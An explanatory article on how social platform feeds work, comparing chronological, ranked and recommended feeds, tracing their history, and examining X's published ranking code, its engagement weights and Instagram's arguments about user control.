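# Algorithmic feeds and user control on social platforms

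## What a feed is and who decides what goes into it

A feed is the ordered list of posts that a person sees on opening a social app such as Instagram, TikTok, Reddit or X (formerly Twitter). People publish far more on these services than anyone could read. On the large platforms, the company's software does most of the choosing among posts, and it learns from what each person has watched, liked and shared. Users also shape their feeds by following accounts, changing settings, picking feeds that other people have made and sometimes building their own. People have argued about how much control users should have for about as long as feeds have existed.

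The follow graph is the record of which accounts each person has chosen to follow. (On Reddit, people join communities instead, which serves much the same purpose.) A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Learned ranking orders posts by how a model trained on past behaviour predicts the reader will react. The model mainly predicts engagement, meaning reactions that a platform can measure, such as likes, replies, shares and time spent on a post. A recommended post is one the platform selects from an account the reader does not follow.

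### Three questions about any feed

People who complain about "the algorithm" tend to conflate three decisions that can vary independently: which posts are eligible to appear, in what order, and who sets the rule.

The follow graph matters most in determining which posts are eligible. Facebook's *Designing a constrained exploration system* (2020), by Instagram's engineers, distinguishes connected systems, in which users choose sources by following them, from unconnected systems, in which the software infers sources from what users do. Its example of the latter is a reader who follows a magazine about spaceship design and regularly likes its posts. The software treats the magazine as a "seed" and looks for accounts that attract engagement from similar people. Posts from those accounts then become eligible, although the reader never asked for them and may never have heard of the accounts.

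Reposts fall between the two. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2023, separates a subscription model, in which people see only what the accounts they follow write, from a network model, in which they also see what those accounts repost. Twitter worked almost purely on the network model until 2016, and people who ask for a chronological feed usually mean this model. A stranger's post can appear in such a feed because someone the reader follows shared it, so it does not count as a recommended post in the sense used here.

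The order of posts in a feed affects what people see because few people reach the end. Instagram's *See Posts you Care About First in your Feed* (2016) reported that people missed an average of 70 percent of their feeds. If the accounts someone follows publish 100 posts in a day and the person reads 30 of them, whoever sorts the posts has largely decided which 30 the person reads, even if all 100 were eligible to appear.

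The answers to the other two questions don't determine who sets the rule. A company can run a strictly chronological feed, and an outsider can write a heavily personalised one. Four common kinds of feed compare as follows.

| Feed | Which posts are eligible | In what order | Who sets the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological following feed | Posts and reposts from followed accounts | Newest first | The platform fixes the sorting; the reader supplies the accounts |
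| Ranked following feed | Posts and reposts from followed accounts | By predicted reaction of this reader | The platform; the reader supplies the accounts |
| "For You" feed | Almost any public post that meets the platform's conditions for recommendation | By predicted reaction of this reader | The platform; following an account is one signal among many |
| Custom feed | Whatever the feed's author specifies | Whatever the author specifies, from simple time order to learned ranking | Someone other than the platform; the reader chooses whether to use it |

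Most apps mix these idealised types. A very common mix is a ranked feed of posts from followed accounts with recommended posts in between. Even in a following feed, the reader doesn't fully control which posts are eligible. According to Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*, the company's software gathers posts from followed accounts and removes those that break its guidelines before ranking the rest.

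*A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* (Edelson, 2025) offers a finer comparison, based on patents, academic papers, leaked design documents and company blog posts about Facebook, TikTok, X, Reddit and YouTube. For each feed, Edelson and colleagues recorded the inventory (the stock of posts it draws on), the data used in ranking, and how far the designers favour active engagement over passive watching, narrow interests over broad appeal, unfamiliar material, and recent material. These differences help explain why two feeds that both rank by predicted reaction can feel quite unlike each other. The platform is the designer in all five cases, so the framework offers little guidance on who should set the rule, which is the main thing that distinguishes a custom feed from the others.

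A chronological feed is an algorithm too. Angus and Nagappa make this point in *Australians could soon be able to choose what appears*, in response to an Australian campaign to make personalised recommendations opt-in. A chronological feed follows a very simple procedure: it takes a collection of posts, sorts them by time and shows the newest first. They concede that this might sound pedantic, but it clears up a confusion. Every feed needs a rule, so a demand to get rid of algorithms cannot be met literally.

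Unlike learned ranking, a chronological feed doesn't learn from the reader's behaviour. It uses only which accounts the reader follows and the time of each post, so two people who follow the same accounts get the same list, and anyone can work out why a given post is at the top. Learned ranking depends on a model and a long record of behaviour, neither of which the reader can usefully inspect. The dispute is partly about whether a feed should learn from behaviour at all and partly about who sets the rule. Someone may enjoy personalisation and still object to one company having sole charge of it.

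### From profiles to recommendations, 2006 to 2023

Facebook had no feed for its first two and a half years. People found out what their friends were doing by visiting their profile pages one at a time. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, later recalled that nobody who put something on a profile could be sure that anyone would see it (Fortune, 2016). The company launched News Feed late at night on 5 September 2006. A day later, Arrington (2006), in *Facebook Users Revolt, Facebook Replies*, described it as a stream of friends' relationship changes, newly joined groups and uploaded pictures, and reported that tens of thousands of users were already unhappy with it.

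The early feed soon acquired a ranking formula, though not a learned one. By 2010 Facebook was using a rule called EdgeRank, which the Knight First Amendment Institute essay sets out. In simplified form:

priority = affinity × item-type weight ÷ age of the item

Affinity was an estimate of how much the reader wanted updates from the person posting, based partly on whether the two had interacted recently. The item-type weight favoured, for example, photos over text. Engineers wrote both by hand. Dividing by age kept the feed roughly in newest-first order, though an older item from a close friend could rank above a newer one from an acquaintance. Machine learning soon replaced EdgeRank, but EdgeRank shows that a feed can use the reader's behaviour to rank items without training a model on that behaviour.

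Twitter and Instagram moved to ranked feeds in 2016. In February Twitter introduced an optional setting to show the "best Tweets first". People who came back after some time away saw a batch of posts that the software predicted they would care about most, with everything else underneath. Both parts still ran newest first, and refreshing the page brought back the live stream. In mid-March Twitter turned the setting on for everyone. Morris (2016), in *Twitter’s Feed is No Longer Live*, reported from company data that opt-outs were in the "low single digits", presumably a percentage. This is rather weak evidence of approval, because it counts only the people who went into their settings to undo a change Twitter had made.

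Instagram announced its own change on 15 March 2016, and Owen (2016) reported that every user had the new feed by 7 June. The company said it would order posts by the reader's likely interest, their relationship with the person posting and how recent the post was, and promised that all the posts would still be there. On both services, then, ranking changed the order of posts, while the accounts a user followed still determined which posts could appear.

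ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, launched the app in 2016 with a feed built around recommendations, an idea it had reportedly tried in several products since 2012. A new user of the For You feed does not need to follow anybody. As TikTok (2020) explained, the app invites newcomers to pick a few categories of interest, or else starts them on generally popular videos, and then adjusts to their likes, comments and replays. Following an account also affects the recommendations, but it is only one of many signals. Watching a longer video to the end is a strong signal, while a creator's follower count is not a direct factor. Following mattered more on Twitter and Instagram at that time, where a post had to come from an account the user followed to appear in their feed.

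Between 2020 and 2023 the older apps gradually made the same change. In August 2020 Instagram began adding Suggested Posts below the last post from followed accounts. Its engineers' guiding principle was "Feels Like Home", and they said they wanted readers to feel as if they had crafted the recommendations themselves, even though readers had not chosen the sources. A year later recommended posts were appearing within the main feed.

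Facebook followed in July 2022 by splitting its app into two tabs. Engadget's *Facebook's latest home feed focuses on recommended content* described a Feeds tab with posts from friends, groups and pages in time order, and a Home tab that would recommend posts from accounts people did not follow. Zuckerberg presented the Feeds tab as a way to gain control, but also said, as The Independent's *Facebook unveils new look Home and Feeds tabs in app refresh* reported, that the app would still open on Home. Home was therefore the default, and people had to switch to Feeds each session to see posts in time order.

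Twitter handled the same issue more abruptly. It extended recommended posts to all its users, including those who had successfully avoided them until then, as Engadget's *Twitter is now pushing recommended tweets to everyone* reported. On 11 January 2023 it introduced two tabs on iPhones, "For you" and "Following". The app opened on "For you" at every launch, according to Android Central's *Twitter now defaults to a TikTok-style feed nobody asked for* (2023). About two weeks later, after complaints, the web version began to reopen on the tab the reader had last used, and Twitter said the phone apps would soon do the same, Fortune (2023) reported.

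### The main apps in 2026

In June 2026 Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote that all the big apps now fill their main feeds with "mostly accounts you never decided to follow", according to the full text in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm*. He dates the switch to 2016 for YouTube and 2023 for X and Threads (Meta's text-based rival to X), with Instagram changing gradually from 2020. The date for X probably marks when recommendations took over the main feed, since recommended posts had appeared there earlier. Mosseri gives no figures for "mostly", and he had a reason to stress the problem because he was introducing a new Instagram feature for adjusting recommendations. Still, the head of a platform has little to gain from admitting that following accounts "quietly stopped working" as a way to shape one's own feed.

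Most of the large apps now keep a feed of followed accounts next to the recommended one, but these feeds don't all order posts the same way. Meta says that "Following" on Instagram shows posts from followed accounts in reverse chronological order. Common Sense Media's *Recommended Content in TikTok* finds that a recommendation algorithm is behind every part of TikTok, including the Following feed. Switching to that feed narrows which posts can appear, but TikTok still decides their order.

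Reddit is the latest platform to divide its home feed. Oberoi (2026), in *Reddit is taking a page out of TikTok's book*, reported on 28 October that the company was introducing a For You feed, which mixes joined communities with recommendations, and a Following feed with joined communities only. The app has no fixed default and reopens on whichever feed the person used last. Twitter adopted this arrangement under pressure in 2023. It makes a person's choice of feed somewhat lasting without requiring them to open the settings.

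Platforms keep changing the rules of their recommended feeds as they see fit. In July 2026, X changed its ranking to favour posts from people who follow each other. Hutchinson (2026) wrote in *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals* that such a fix should hardly have been necessary. Tom's Guide reported in *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* that Musk, X's owner, announced two further changes to the For You feed in October.

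Smaller networks have divided the decisions differently. Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, has generally kept to chronological timelines of posts from accounts the user follows. Bluesky, which resembles the old Twitter, also has a chronological following feed, and lets users choose from thousands of custom feeds made by other people and organisations.

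## How a ranking system chooses posts for one person

X's "For You" feed is the easiest place to see how learned ranking works, because X has published much of its code. On 10 January 2026, Musk promised to open the code within a week and update it every four weeks. The first release came on 20 January (PPC Land, 2026), but the next large update didn't come until 15 May. Another on 13 August revealed considerably more, and by late November X was releasing new versions about once a week.

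X's May documentation (X, 2026) describes the same sequence of steps as its January version. When a reader opens the feed, the software fetches their history, collects posts that might suit them, removes some, scores the rest, adjusts the scores and shows the highest-scoring posts.

### Collecting candidates

The history consists of the reader's recent engagement. The software also fetches the list of accounts they follow. Since May, it has fetched details such as their IP address, the topics they follow and the posts they have already seen.

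It then selects posts to score, called candidates, from two sources. A store called Thunder holds recent posts in memory and supplies the ones from accounts the reader follows. A component called Phoenix searches everyone else's posts and supplies the recommended posts in the finished feed.

Running a large model on every recent post for every reader would take far too much computing, so Phoenix starts with a less demanding method based on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents something, and things that attract similar behaviour have similar embeddings. Phoenix produces them with two neural networks, called towers. One tower turns the reader's details and engagement history into an embedding, and the other turns each post into an embedding of the same length. To estimate how well a post suits a reader, the software calculates the dot product of the two embeddings by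 multiplying them number by number and adding up the results.

If each embedding had only two numbers, a reader's might be (0.8, 0.1). A post at (0.9, 0.2) would score 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and a post at (0.1, 0.9) would score 0.17, so Phoenix would retrieve the first post. Real embeddings are much longer. The small demonstration model that X released in May uses 256 numbers per embedding. Training sets these numbers, and nobody decides what each one should represent.

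Keeping the towers separate saves a great deal of computation because a post's embedding doesn't depend on who is reading. The software can compute it once and use it for everybody, so only the reader's embedding has to be fresh. In *xAI*, a close reading of the May code, Bessi (2026) noted that the demonstration compares the reader with every post in a sample collection, but thought X's live system almost certainly uses an approximate search that skips most of those comparisons. According to helloai's *x just open sourced its algorithm*, the search returns a few thousand posts.

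Retrieval gets less attention than ranking, but it determines which recommended posts can be ranked. If retrieval misses a post from an account the reader doesn't follow, the ranking system never scores it, even if the reader would have liked it.

Before scoring any posts, the software removes duplicates, old posts, the reader's own posts, paywalled posts the reader can't open and posts that have already appeared. It tracks which posts have appeared with Bloom filters, compact records that occasionally produce a false match, so it presumably also removes a few posts the reader has never seen. It also removes all posts from accounts the reader has blocked or muted and all posts containing words the reader has muted, whatever the model would have predicted for them. Muting a word is one of the few points in the process where the reader sets a rule.

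### Predicting reactions

A second model scores the remaining candidates. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, and X adapted it from Grok-1, a language model that Musk's company xAI had released openly. The model uses the reader's engagement history to estimate, for each candidate, separate probabilities that the reader will like the post, reply to it, repost it, open it, linger on it, follow its author, mark it "not interested", mute or block its author, or report it. The May documentation lists 15 such actions, and Bessi counted 22 in the code.

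Transformers normally let every item in the input affect the calculation for every other item. In *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, codepointer explains that X blocks the connections between candidate posts, so each post's score depends only on the post itself and the reader's history. A post therefore gets the same score whichever posts are in the batch with it, and the software can store and reuse that score. But the model cannot mark down the tenth post about the same football match. If one scores highly, the others probably will too, and later steps have to deal with the repetition.

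The Grok name has caused some confusion about what the ranking model does. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* describes Grok's role in prioritising posts as unclear. On Bessi's reading of the May code, no chatbot reads the candidate posts and chooses among them. The ranking model works from patterns of engagement and has no direct representation of what a post is about. A separate service called Grox classifies posts, including for spam and rule violations, and transcribes audio from videos. The Grok language model gives Grox a list of current topics.

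X says it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". Older ranking systems depended on hundreds of these features, which are measurements that engineers expected to be informative and programmed one at a time. Bessi disputes X's claim. For instance, an engineer chose to include in the May code a measure of the overlap between the accounts the reader follows and the accounts the author follows. This is the number of accounts both follow divided by the number either follows, which the code estimates from a 256-number summary of each person's list. X's claim is fair insofar as the model learns how the inputs relate to reactions, but people still choose many of the inputs and how much each predicted reaction counts.

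### Turning predictions into a score

The formula that combines the predictions is simple:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

The software multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds the results. Likes, replies and shares have positive weights, while mutes, blocks and reports have negative ones. A few terms use a predicted quantity, such as seconds of viewing time, instead of a probability.

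An invented example shows how much the ranking depends on the weights. Suppose the system counts only three actions, giving a like a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a report −300. It has two posts to rank, a friend's holiday photo and a stranger's provocative remark.

| Candidate | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of a report | Score with reply weight 10 | Score with reply weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
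| Friend's photo | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Stranger's provocation | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.39 | 0.04 |

The photo scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. The provocation scores 0.04 + 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.39 and ranks first, even though the reader is less likely to like it and might report it. If an engineer cuts the reply weight from 10 to 3, the photo scores 0.13 and the provocation 0.04, so the photo ranks first.

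The reader and the predictions are the same in the last two columns. The predictions are factual estimates, which a better model can improve. Greater accuracy can't settle what the weights should be, because a weight is a judgement about how much a reply matters compared with a like or a report. On X, the company makes this judgement. Bessi found that the May code loads every weight from settings that engineers adjust outside the code. The model bases its predictions on the reader's behaviour, but the reader has no say in the weights.

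X's January and May releases left out the real weights, which became public in August. In the thread *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm*, an X user called Malk listed weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying a post's link, −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for a report. The weight for a reply rises to 20 when the reader and the author follow each other, which fits X's July change to favour such pairs.

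These weights, applied to the invented probabilities, give the stranger's provocation a score of 0.15. The friend's photo scores 0.25 if the two friends follow each other on X and only 0.10 if they don't. A single decision about mutual followers can therefore be enough to put a friend above or below a stranger, though X's real formula has many more terms and might rank these posts differently.

The weight of −234 applies to the *predicted* chance that a particular reader will report the post. A chance of 1 in 2,000 lowers the post's score by about 0.12, roughly what a 23 percent chance of a like adds. An actual report can lower the post's score for other people by changing later predictions, but the software doesn't deduct 234 points for it. Malk also misread the formula in telling readers that one angry person's report does more damage than 400 likes can repair.

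The weights have kept changing. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread written with the help of an AI model that goes through each release, another user, Mick, traced the weight for "not interested" from −43.2 in August through several steps to −55.72 in early December. Mick concluded that a predicted "not interested" now lowers a post's score more. That is true compared with the previous week, but the weight of a like had also risen, to 0.708, so the penalty fell from the equivalent of about 86 likes in August to about 79 in December. The ratios between weights largely determine the order of posts, so an increase in a single weight can easily be misleading.

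The value of a reply relative to a like has also changed since 2023. The weights Twitter published that year gave a reply 13.5 and a like 0.5, according to *Engagement Weight Calculator* by ernests, so a reply was worth 27 likes. In August 2026, a reply was worth 10 likes, or 40 between people who follow each other.

More changes are probably on the way. In October, Musk said X was developing models to predict viewing time and completed reading more accurately, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). By December the formula contained 31 scores, by Mick's count. One predicted whether the reader would finish a video, but its weight was zero, so it did not yet affect ranking.

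### Adjusting the scores and filling the feed

The model scores each post separately, so one prolific author could take over the top of the feed. X prevents this with a multiplier. The software sorts the candidates by score and works down the list, and every further post by the same author has its score multiplied by

(1 − floor) × decay^n + floor

where *n* is the number of that author's posts already counted. The first post has *n* = 0 and keeps its full score. Malk reported that the second keeps 62 percent, the third 44 percent, and that the figure never falls below 25 percent. Those numbers fit a decay of 0.5 and a floor of 0.25. Malk took this to mean that posting often now hurts an author. The rule is milder than that, since an author's best candidate for a given reader loses nothing and only the weaker ones drop.

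The rule limits repetition by author but does little about repetition of subject. In May, X was also testing a method that favours posts unlike those it has already selected, but Bessi found that the method was controlled by a switch that appeared to be off for most readers.

Mintlify's *scoring and ranking*, a guide to X's code from early 2026, describes another multiplier, which applies only to posts from accounts the reader doesn't follow. A factor below 1 favours accounts the reader follows, and a factor above 1 favours strangers. The balance between friends and strangers, a common source of complaints about feeds, thus depends partly on one number that X can change quickly.

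Bessi found that a separate model scores posts for people with little history, and that many new accounts have a separate factor for strangers' posts because the few accounts they follow can't fill a feed. The topics a newcomer picks can also guide which posts are retrieved. Two people who follow the same accounts may therefore see rather different feeds if one joined recently.

Finally, the software takes the highest-scoring posts and removes deleted posts, spam, violent material and repeated branches of the same conversation. It also adds advertisements at this stage. These come from a separate system, and the main model doesn't rank them against ordinary posts, but they can still affect the order of those posts. Advertisers don't want to appear beside offensive material, and one of the two methods in the May code rearranges the feed to put each advertisement between two posts rated as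 safe, moving riskier posts elsewhere.

### The feedback loop

The software records what the reader does with each feed and uses that history to choose posts for the next one, which creates a feedback loop between what it shows and what it learns. Readers can react only to posts they have seen, so the history contains no evidence about the posts that ranking left out.

Suppose the reader in the invented example sees the stranger's provocation and writes an irritated reply, which is added to the reader's history. On the next visit, the reader's embedding has moved a little towards posts that draw replies from people with similar histories, so retrieval finds more of them, and the ranking model's estimate that the reader will reply goes up. The friend's photo was too far down to be noticed, so it got no response. After a few weeks, the reader gets a lot of provocations and has a history of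 responding to them, but may not have wanted such posts.

This loop doesn't depend on retraining, because the history is an input to the model every time it ranks posts. Retraining adds a slower loop across all users. Each new version of the model learns from reactions to posts that earlier versions selected, so it may have the same blind spots. The published design makes both loops possible, but measuring how strong they are in practice would take an experiment or records of what people saw and did over time.

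Parts of the system have the opposite effect. Negative weights lower the ranking of posts that the reader seems likely to reject, and the limit on repeated authors leaves room for others. X also deliberately shows people some posts it has little evidence about. In August, according to Malk, it began to put one recent post from an account with fewer than 1,000 followers into people's feeds. By December the follower limit was 50,000, and Mick described a trial that places a post around sixteenth in strangers' feeds for its first two hours or 200 views. Early likes help decide which posts get a trial. Without these trials, a newcomer's post might never collect the reactions it needs to be recommended.

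If replies earn a high score, some authors will write posts to provoke them, and the model will correctly predict that those posts get replies. X has started to label posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. According to its own description, predicted replies will not count towards the ranking of posts labelled as reply bait. The company is trying to separate replies that people wanted to write from replies that an author provoked, which the formula alone cannot do.

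### What published code can and cannot show

PPC Land found that the January release left out the weights, the trained model, the training data and the advertising code. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called it a "redacted" version of the algorithm. He objected that it created a pretence of transparency without being much use for an audit. Messing used almost the same words about the 2023 release in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*

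X has since filled several of these gaps. The May update added the advertising code and a trained two-layer model small enough for outsiders to run on a sample of posts about sport. Bessi called it a toy and said the live model was almost certainly at least ten times larger in every respect. PCWPlus reported in *Most már megnézheted, hogy az X algoritmusa visszafogta-e a posztjaidat* that the August update covered the filters and the parameters that set the value of each reaction. The update also included a tool that shows people the labels limiting the visibility of their account or posts, according to Hutchinson's *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (2026).

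Thickstun's criticism is therefore out of date on the weights, but it still applies to auditing, because X has apparently not released the full live model or the behaviour records it was trained on. A score is a weight multiplied by a probability, and only the weights are public. Outsiders can now check how much X values a reply compared with a like, but they cannot calculate which of two posts a particular reader will see first, since that depends on the live model and the reader's private history.

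The same gap makes bias hard to find. If the model predicted more engagement for one party's posts than for another's, the bias would be spread across millions of learned numbers, and reading the code wouldn't reveal it. Researchers studying X's political effects therefore have to measure what happens to people who use the feed.

Published code may also differ from the code that is running. Bessi found several versions of the ranking model in use at the same time, with switches that assign groups of readers to different versions. In the public code, Mick saw the software fetch reply-bait labels for the top 200 candidates, but the last switch, which would remove the points, was missing. Mick guessed that it was on but could not confirm it. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported that in July Musk promised to open all of X's code after a security review and to invite outsiders to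 check that the running system matches it. Such a check would be more useful than another large release, because published code alone cannot prove that X is using it.

Publishing the ranking rule has probably helped authors more than readers so far. Authors can look up the labels on their posts, and threads such as Malk's and Mick's offer advice based on each release about how to reach more people. Readers can learn the rule, which helps them argue about it, but publication doesn't let them change it.

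Meta, by contrast, explains Instagram's ranking in ordinary language and publishes neither code nor weights. The process is similar in outline to X's. Instagram's software gathers posts from followed accounts, uses a lightweight model to pick about 700, then scores and orders about 500 of those, while trying to balance photos, videos and other formats. Bessi found no equivalent of the lightweight model between retrieval and ranking at X.

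X and Instagram differ more in how they handle posts from accounts a person doesn't follow. X's model scores posts from followed accounts and recommended posts together, so a friend's post competes directly with posts from everyone else on the platform. Meta says that a separate system handles suggested posts on Instagram. But several of the predictions it lists for the main system use whether a post is recommended as a signal, so the two systems may be less separate than Meta's description suggests.

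Meta explains why it makes certain predictions more openly than X's documentation does. Instagram estimates how likely the reader is to skip a post, turn on a video's sound or send the post to a friend. It also estimates how likely the first post is to keep the reader in the feed for the rest of the session, so Meta is fairly open that holding people's attention is one of its aims. Instagram uses likes, comments, reshares and time spent to predict how likely the reader is to "enjoy" a post, but Meta doesn't indicate how much any of these counts. Users also can't find out which prediction takes priority when enjoyment and a longer session favor different posts.

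## What following accounts gives a reader and what it leaves out

Learned ranking infers what a reader wants from what the reader has done. Following an account is a direct request for a source, made before the reader knows what the source will post. The reader usually has to take all of the account's posts or none, so someone who follows a biologist for news about fungi also gets the biologist's opinions on football. A ranking model may learn to place the football posts lower, but the follow records only that the reader chose the biologist.

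The list of accounts a reader follows is predictable because it changes only when the reader adds or removes one. Replying angrily to a stranger can bring more posts from similar strangers into X's "For You" feed, but not into a feed limited to followed accounts. The list is also easy to check, and the reader can unfollow any account that has become tiresome. The platform still has some indirect influence, since its ranking affects whom people follow.

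People who choose chronological feeds tend to value their transparency. In *Understanding Decentralized Social Feed Curation on Mastodon*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) asked 11 Mastodon users about their feeds, and eight liked the time order for this reason. One said that after 12 hours away she could catch up on 12 hours of posts and see exactly what she had missed. Participants objected to models tuned for engagement, not to all algorithms, and one was fairly content with Bluesky because people can create their own algorithms there. Because the researchers recruited through Mastodon, they were unlikely to meet many people who had tried a chronological network and given up on it. Even so, one participant missed having software push the most relevant posts to the top.

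The quality of a following feed depends on the accounts in it. Angus and Nagappa point out that a strictly chronological feed can still contain rage bait, misinformation and misogyny if followed accounts share them. An academic quoted in Scimex's *Expert Reaction* doubted that a return to chronological feeds would do much about filter bubbles, partly because of whom people choose to follow.

### The new-user problem

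A feed that relies on followed accounts is empty until a newcomer finds accounts to follow. Angus and Nagappa describe how a new network can feel remarkably empty to someone who doesn't know whom to follow. TikTok avoids this problem by starting newcomers on popular videos.

How many accounts a newcomer needs to follow to fill a feed depends on how often those accounts post. Ten friends who each post once a week provide between one and two posts a day, and it would take 350 such friends to provide 50. Ten busy news outlets could post that many in an afternoon, so a newcomer has a good reason to follow some. A few years later, those outlets may make friends' posts hard to find. Mastodon's own research, which Angus and Nagappa cite, found that users struggled to keep up with the volume of posts as they followed more accounts.

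Mastodon newcomers can also look for accounts to follow in feeds other than the home feed. Liu and colleagues describe a local feed of public posts from everyone on the user's server, a federated feed of public posts that the server has fetched from elsewhere, and an explore feed of trending posts. The first two run in time order. The explore feed ranks posts by age and by how many people have boosted (reposted) or favourited them, without using the reader's own history. Browsing these feeds may work well on a small server. On mastodon.social, the largest, the local and federated feeds gain about a dozen posts every second, according to *Taking Control of Your Timeline*, an essay from the newsletter Fediverse Report, which calls them literally impossible to read.

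### How frequent posters crowd out friends

Suppose a reader follows 90 friends who each post once a week and ten publishers that each post 20 times a day. The friends produce about 13 posts a day and the publishers produce 200, so friends are 90 percent of the accounts but only about 6 percent of the posts. If everyone posts evenly around the clock and the reader looks at the newest 50 posts, about three come from friends. Those 50 posts go back less than six hours, so someone who reads in the evening misses what friends posted at breakfast.

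The friends' share is low because newest-first order gives every post an equal claim to space, and an account that posts 140 times a week gets 140 times the space of an account that posts once. A simple limit changes this. If the feed shows at most a fixed number of posts per account per day, then

friends' share = friends' posts ÷ (friends' posts + publishers × limit)

for any limit between 1 and 20. The friends lose nothing, because none of them posts more than once in a day.

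| Daily limit per account | Posts in the feed per day | Friends' share | Friends' posts among the newest 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 213 | 6% | 3 |
| 5 | 63 | 20% | 10 |
| 2 | 33 | 39% | All 13 |
| 1 | 23 | 56% | All 13 |

With a limit of two, friends' share rises from 6 to about 39 percent, and the reader can finish the day's feed with time to spare. The software only has to count posts, so it needs no model and no record of what the reader has watched or liked. X already applies a softer version when it lowers the scores of repeated authors, but a limit would also work in a feed without scores.

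The limit hides 180 of the publishers' 200 posts, and the two it keeps from each publisher may not be the important ones. It would also hide most of a friend's ten wedding photos if the friend posted them separately. A publisher could get around the limit by opening more accounts. Someone also has to choose the number, although a platform could easily let the reader do that.

Real posting is lopsided, like the invented numbers. *Fairness in Online Social Network Timelines* (2018) found that a few publishers on Facebook produced thousands of posts during the study, while most produced tens.

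### Mosseri's argument about brands and publishers

Instagram's Adam Mosseri made the crowding argument to Australian journalists in September 2026, while the government was consulting on a law that would let people choose a default feed of accounts they follow. The Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* outlines the law. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Instagram Chief warns against eliminating algorithms* that the briefing was meant to launch a series in which celebrities talk about how algorithms help them explore their interests. In *Instagram chief thinks a chronological feed is 'much worse'*, Schoon (2026) quotes Mosseri as saying that a chronological feed gets "overwhelmed with content from companies, brands, and publishers". Mosseri said that creators get drowned out, and friends even more so. He also warned that engagement can fall by as much as half.

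The arithmetic supports Mosseri if the reader follows some busy accounts and the feed has no limit per account. A reader who follows only friends doesn't have the problem, and others can reduce it by unfollowing a few publishers. Dropping five of the ten in the example raises the friends' share from 6 to 11 percent, a fairly small gain for losing half of one's news. The limit of two posts per account works much better. Mosseri has found a real fault in plain newest-first order, but it doesn't show that a feed needs to learn from behaviour.

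Learned ranking doesn't guarantee that friends' posts come first either. It could put all 13 of them at the top or place them below posts from strangers. Social Media Today reported in 2024 that recommendations supplied half of what people saw on Instagram. A stranger's video gets in the way of someone looking for a friend's holiday photos about as much as a publisher's headline does.

The Next Web's *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* calls the point about brands the stronger half of Mosseri's case, but argues that Instagram created the problem. It says professional accounts post so much because the ranked feed rewarded them for it, and that switching off the ranking won't undo the habit.

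The article gives no data for this, and the habit seems to be older than ranking. *Scheduling Broadcasts in a Network of Timelines* (2016) describes posting fast enough to fill every follower's timeline as the naive way to get noticed. Its Twitter data come from 2011, five years before Twitter began ranking. In the example, if one publisher goes from 20 posts a day to 40, its share of the chronological feed rises from 9 to 17 percent. If all ten do the same, friends' share falls to 3 percent. Ranking may well have encouraged frequent posting on Instagram, but a chronological feed rewards it too. Under a limit of two posts a day, the extra 20 posts gain the publisher nothing.

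The same Twitter study offers some support for a limit. It found that people reacted less to tweets that were part of a run of consecutive tweets by one author. The difference was statistically significant, although the study's reconstruction of each person's timeline was rough. But the study also suggests that spacing out posts from celebrities and news channels would bring little benefit, because fans seek those posts out. A reader who follows a news service to see every bulletin would not want the platform to hide 18 of them.

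### Mosseri's argument about supply

Mosseri's case for recommended posts starts from nearly the opposite problem, that the accounts a person follows post too little. In May 2025 the journalist Peter Kafka, on the podcast *Channels*, asked him why everyone who runs a social app thinks people are better off with an algorithmic feed than one they build themselves. Mosseri answered that it was "the only way to grow these experiences". Someone might follow 200 accounts, he said, and one in ten of them has posted, which leaves 20 posts. Instagram can arrange those in about 2.4 quintillion ways, but a reader who gets to the end has still seen the same 20 posts. People publish something like a billion posts a day, and a few of those will probably interest the reader more than any of the 20.

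In an earlier version quoted by Social Media Today, he said a person follows a few hundred or perhaps a few thousand accounts, which together supply 100 or 200 posts a day, against hundreds of millions from everyone else. Followed accounts supply up to ten times as many posts in that version, so the figure of 20 is best taken as an illustration. Instagram's software also shortlists about 700 posts before scoring them, which would hardly be necessary in a system built for readers with 20 posts. A shortlist that long may, however, cover several days or occur mostly for people who follow thousands of accounts.

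Mosseri argues both that brands and publishers overwhelm the following feed and that it has too few posts. Both can be true if the shortage is of posts from friends. In the crowding example, 90 friends supply only 13 posts a day, and publishers supply far more. Mosseri described roughly this pattern to Kafka. He said people across the industry are posting less to public feeds because they share more through stories and private messages, and those who still post publicly are increasingly professional creators. Instagram's reasons have changed accordingly. In 2016 it defended ranking by saying people had too many posts to read, but by 2025 Mosseri was defending recommendations by saying they had too few.

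When readers run out of friends' posts, recommended posts give them something else to look at, though not more from their friends. Many people no doubt enjoy this, which is a good reason to offer recommendations but a weaker reason to mix them into the rest of the feed. Instagram originally placed Suggested Posts below everything from followed accounts, which gave readers more to look at without pushing friends' posts further down.

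Kafka asked whether the decline in posting might be a sign that the apps were doing something wrong. Mosseri didn't think so, and compared posting to a feed with yelling from a roof to 100 people in the hope that 20 hear. People will say far more to one friend in private, and those who no longer post may still want to be entertained. This explains why messaging is attractive, but it doesn't rule out Kafka's suggestion. If recommended videos take up most of the feed, fewer of those 100 people will see a post, which makes posting even less worthwhile.

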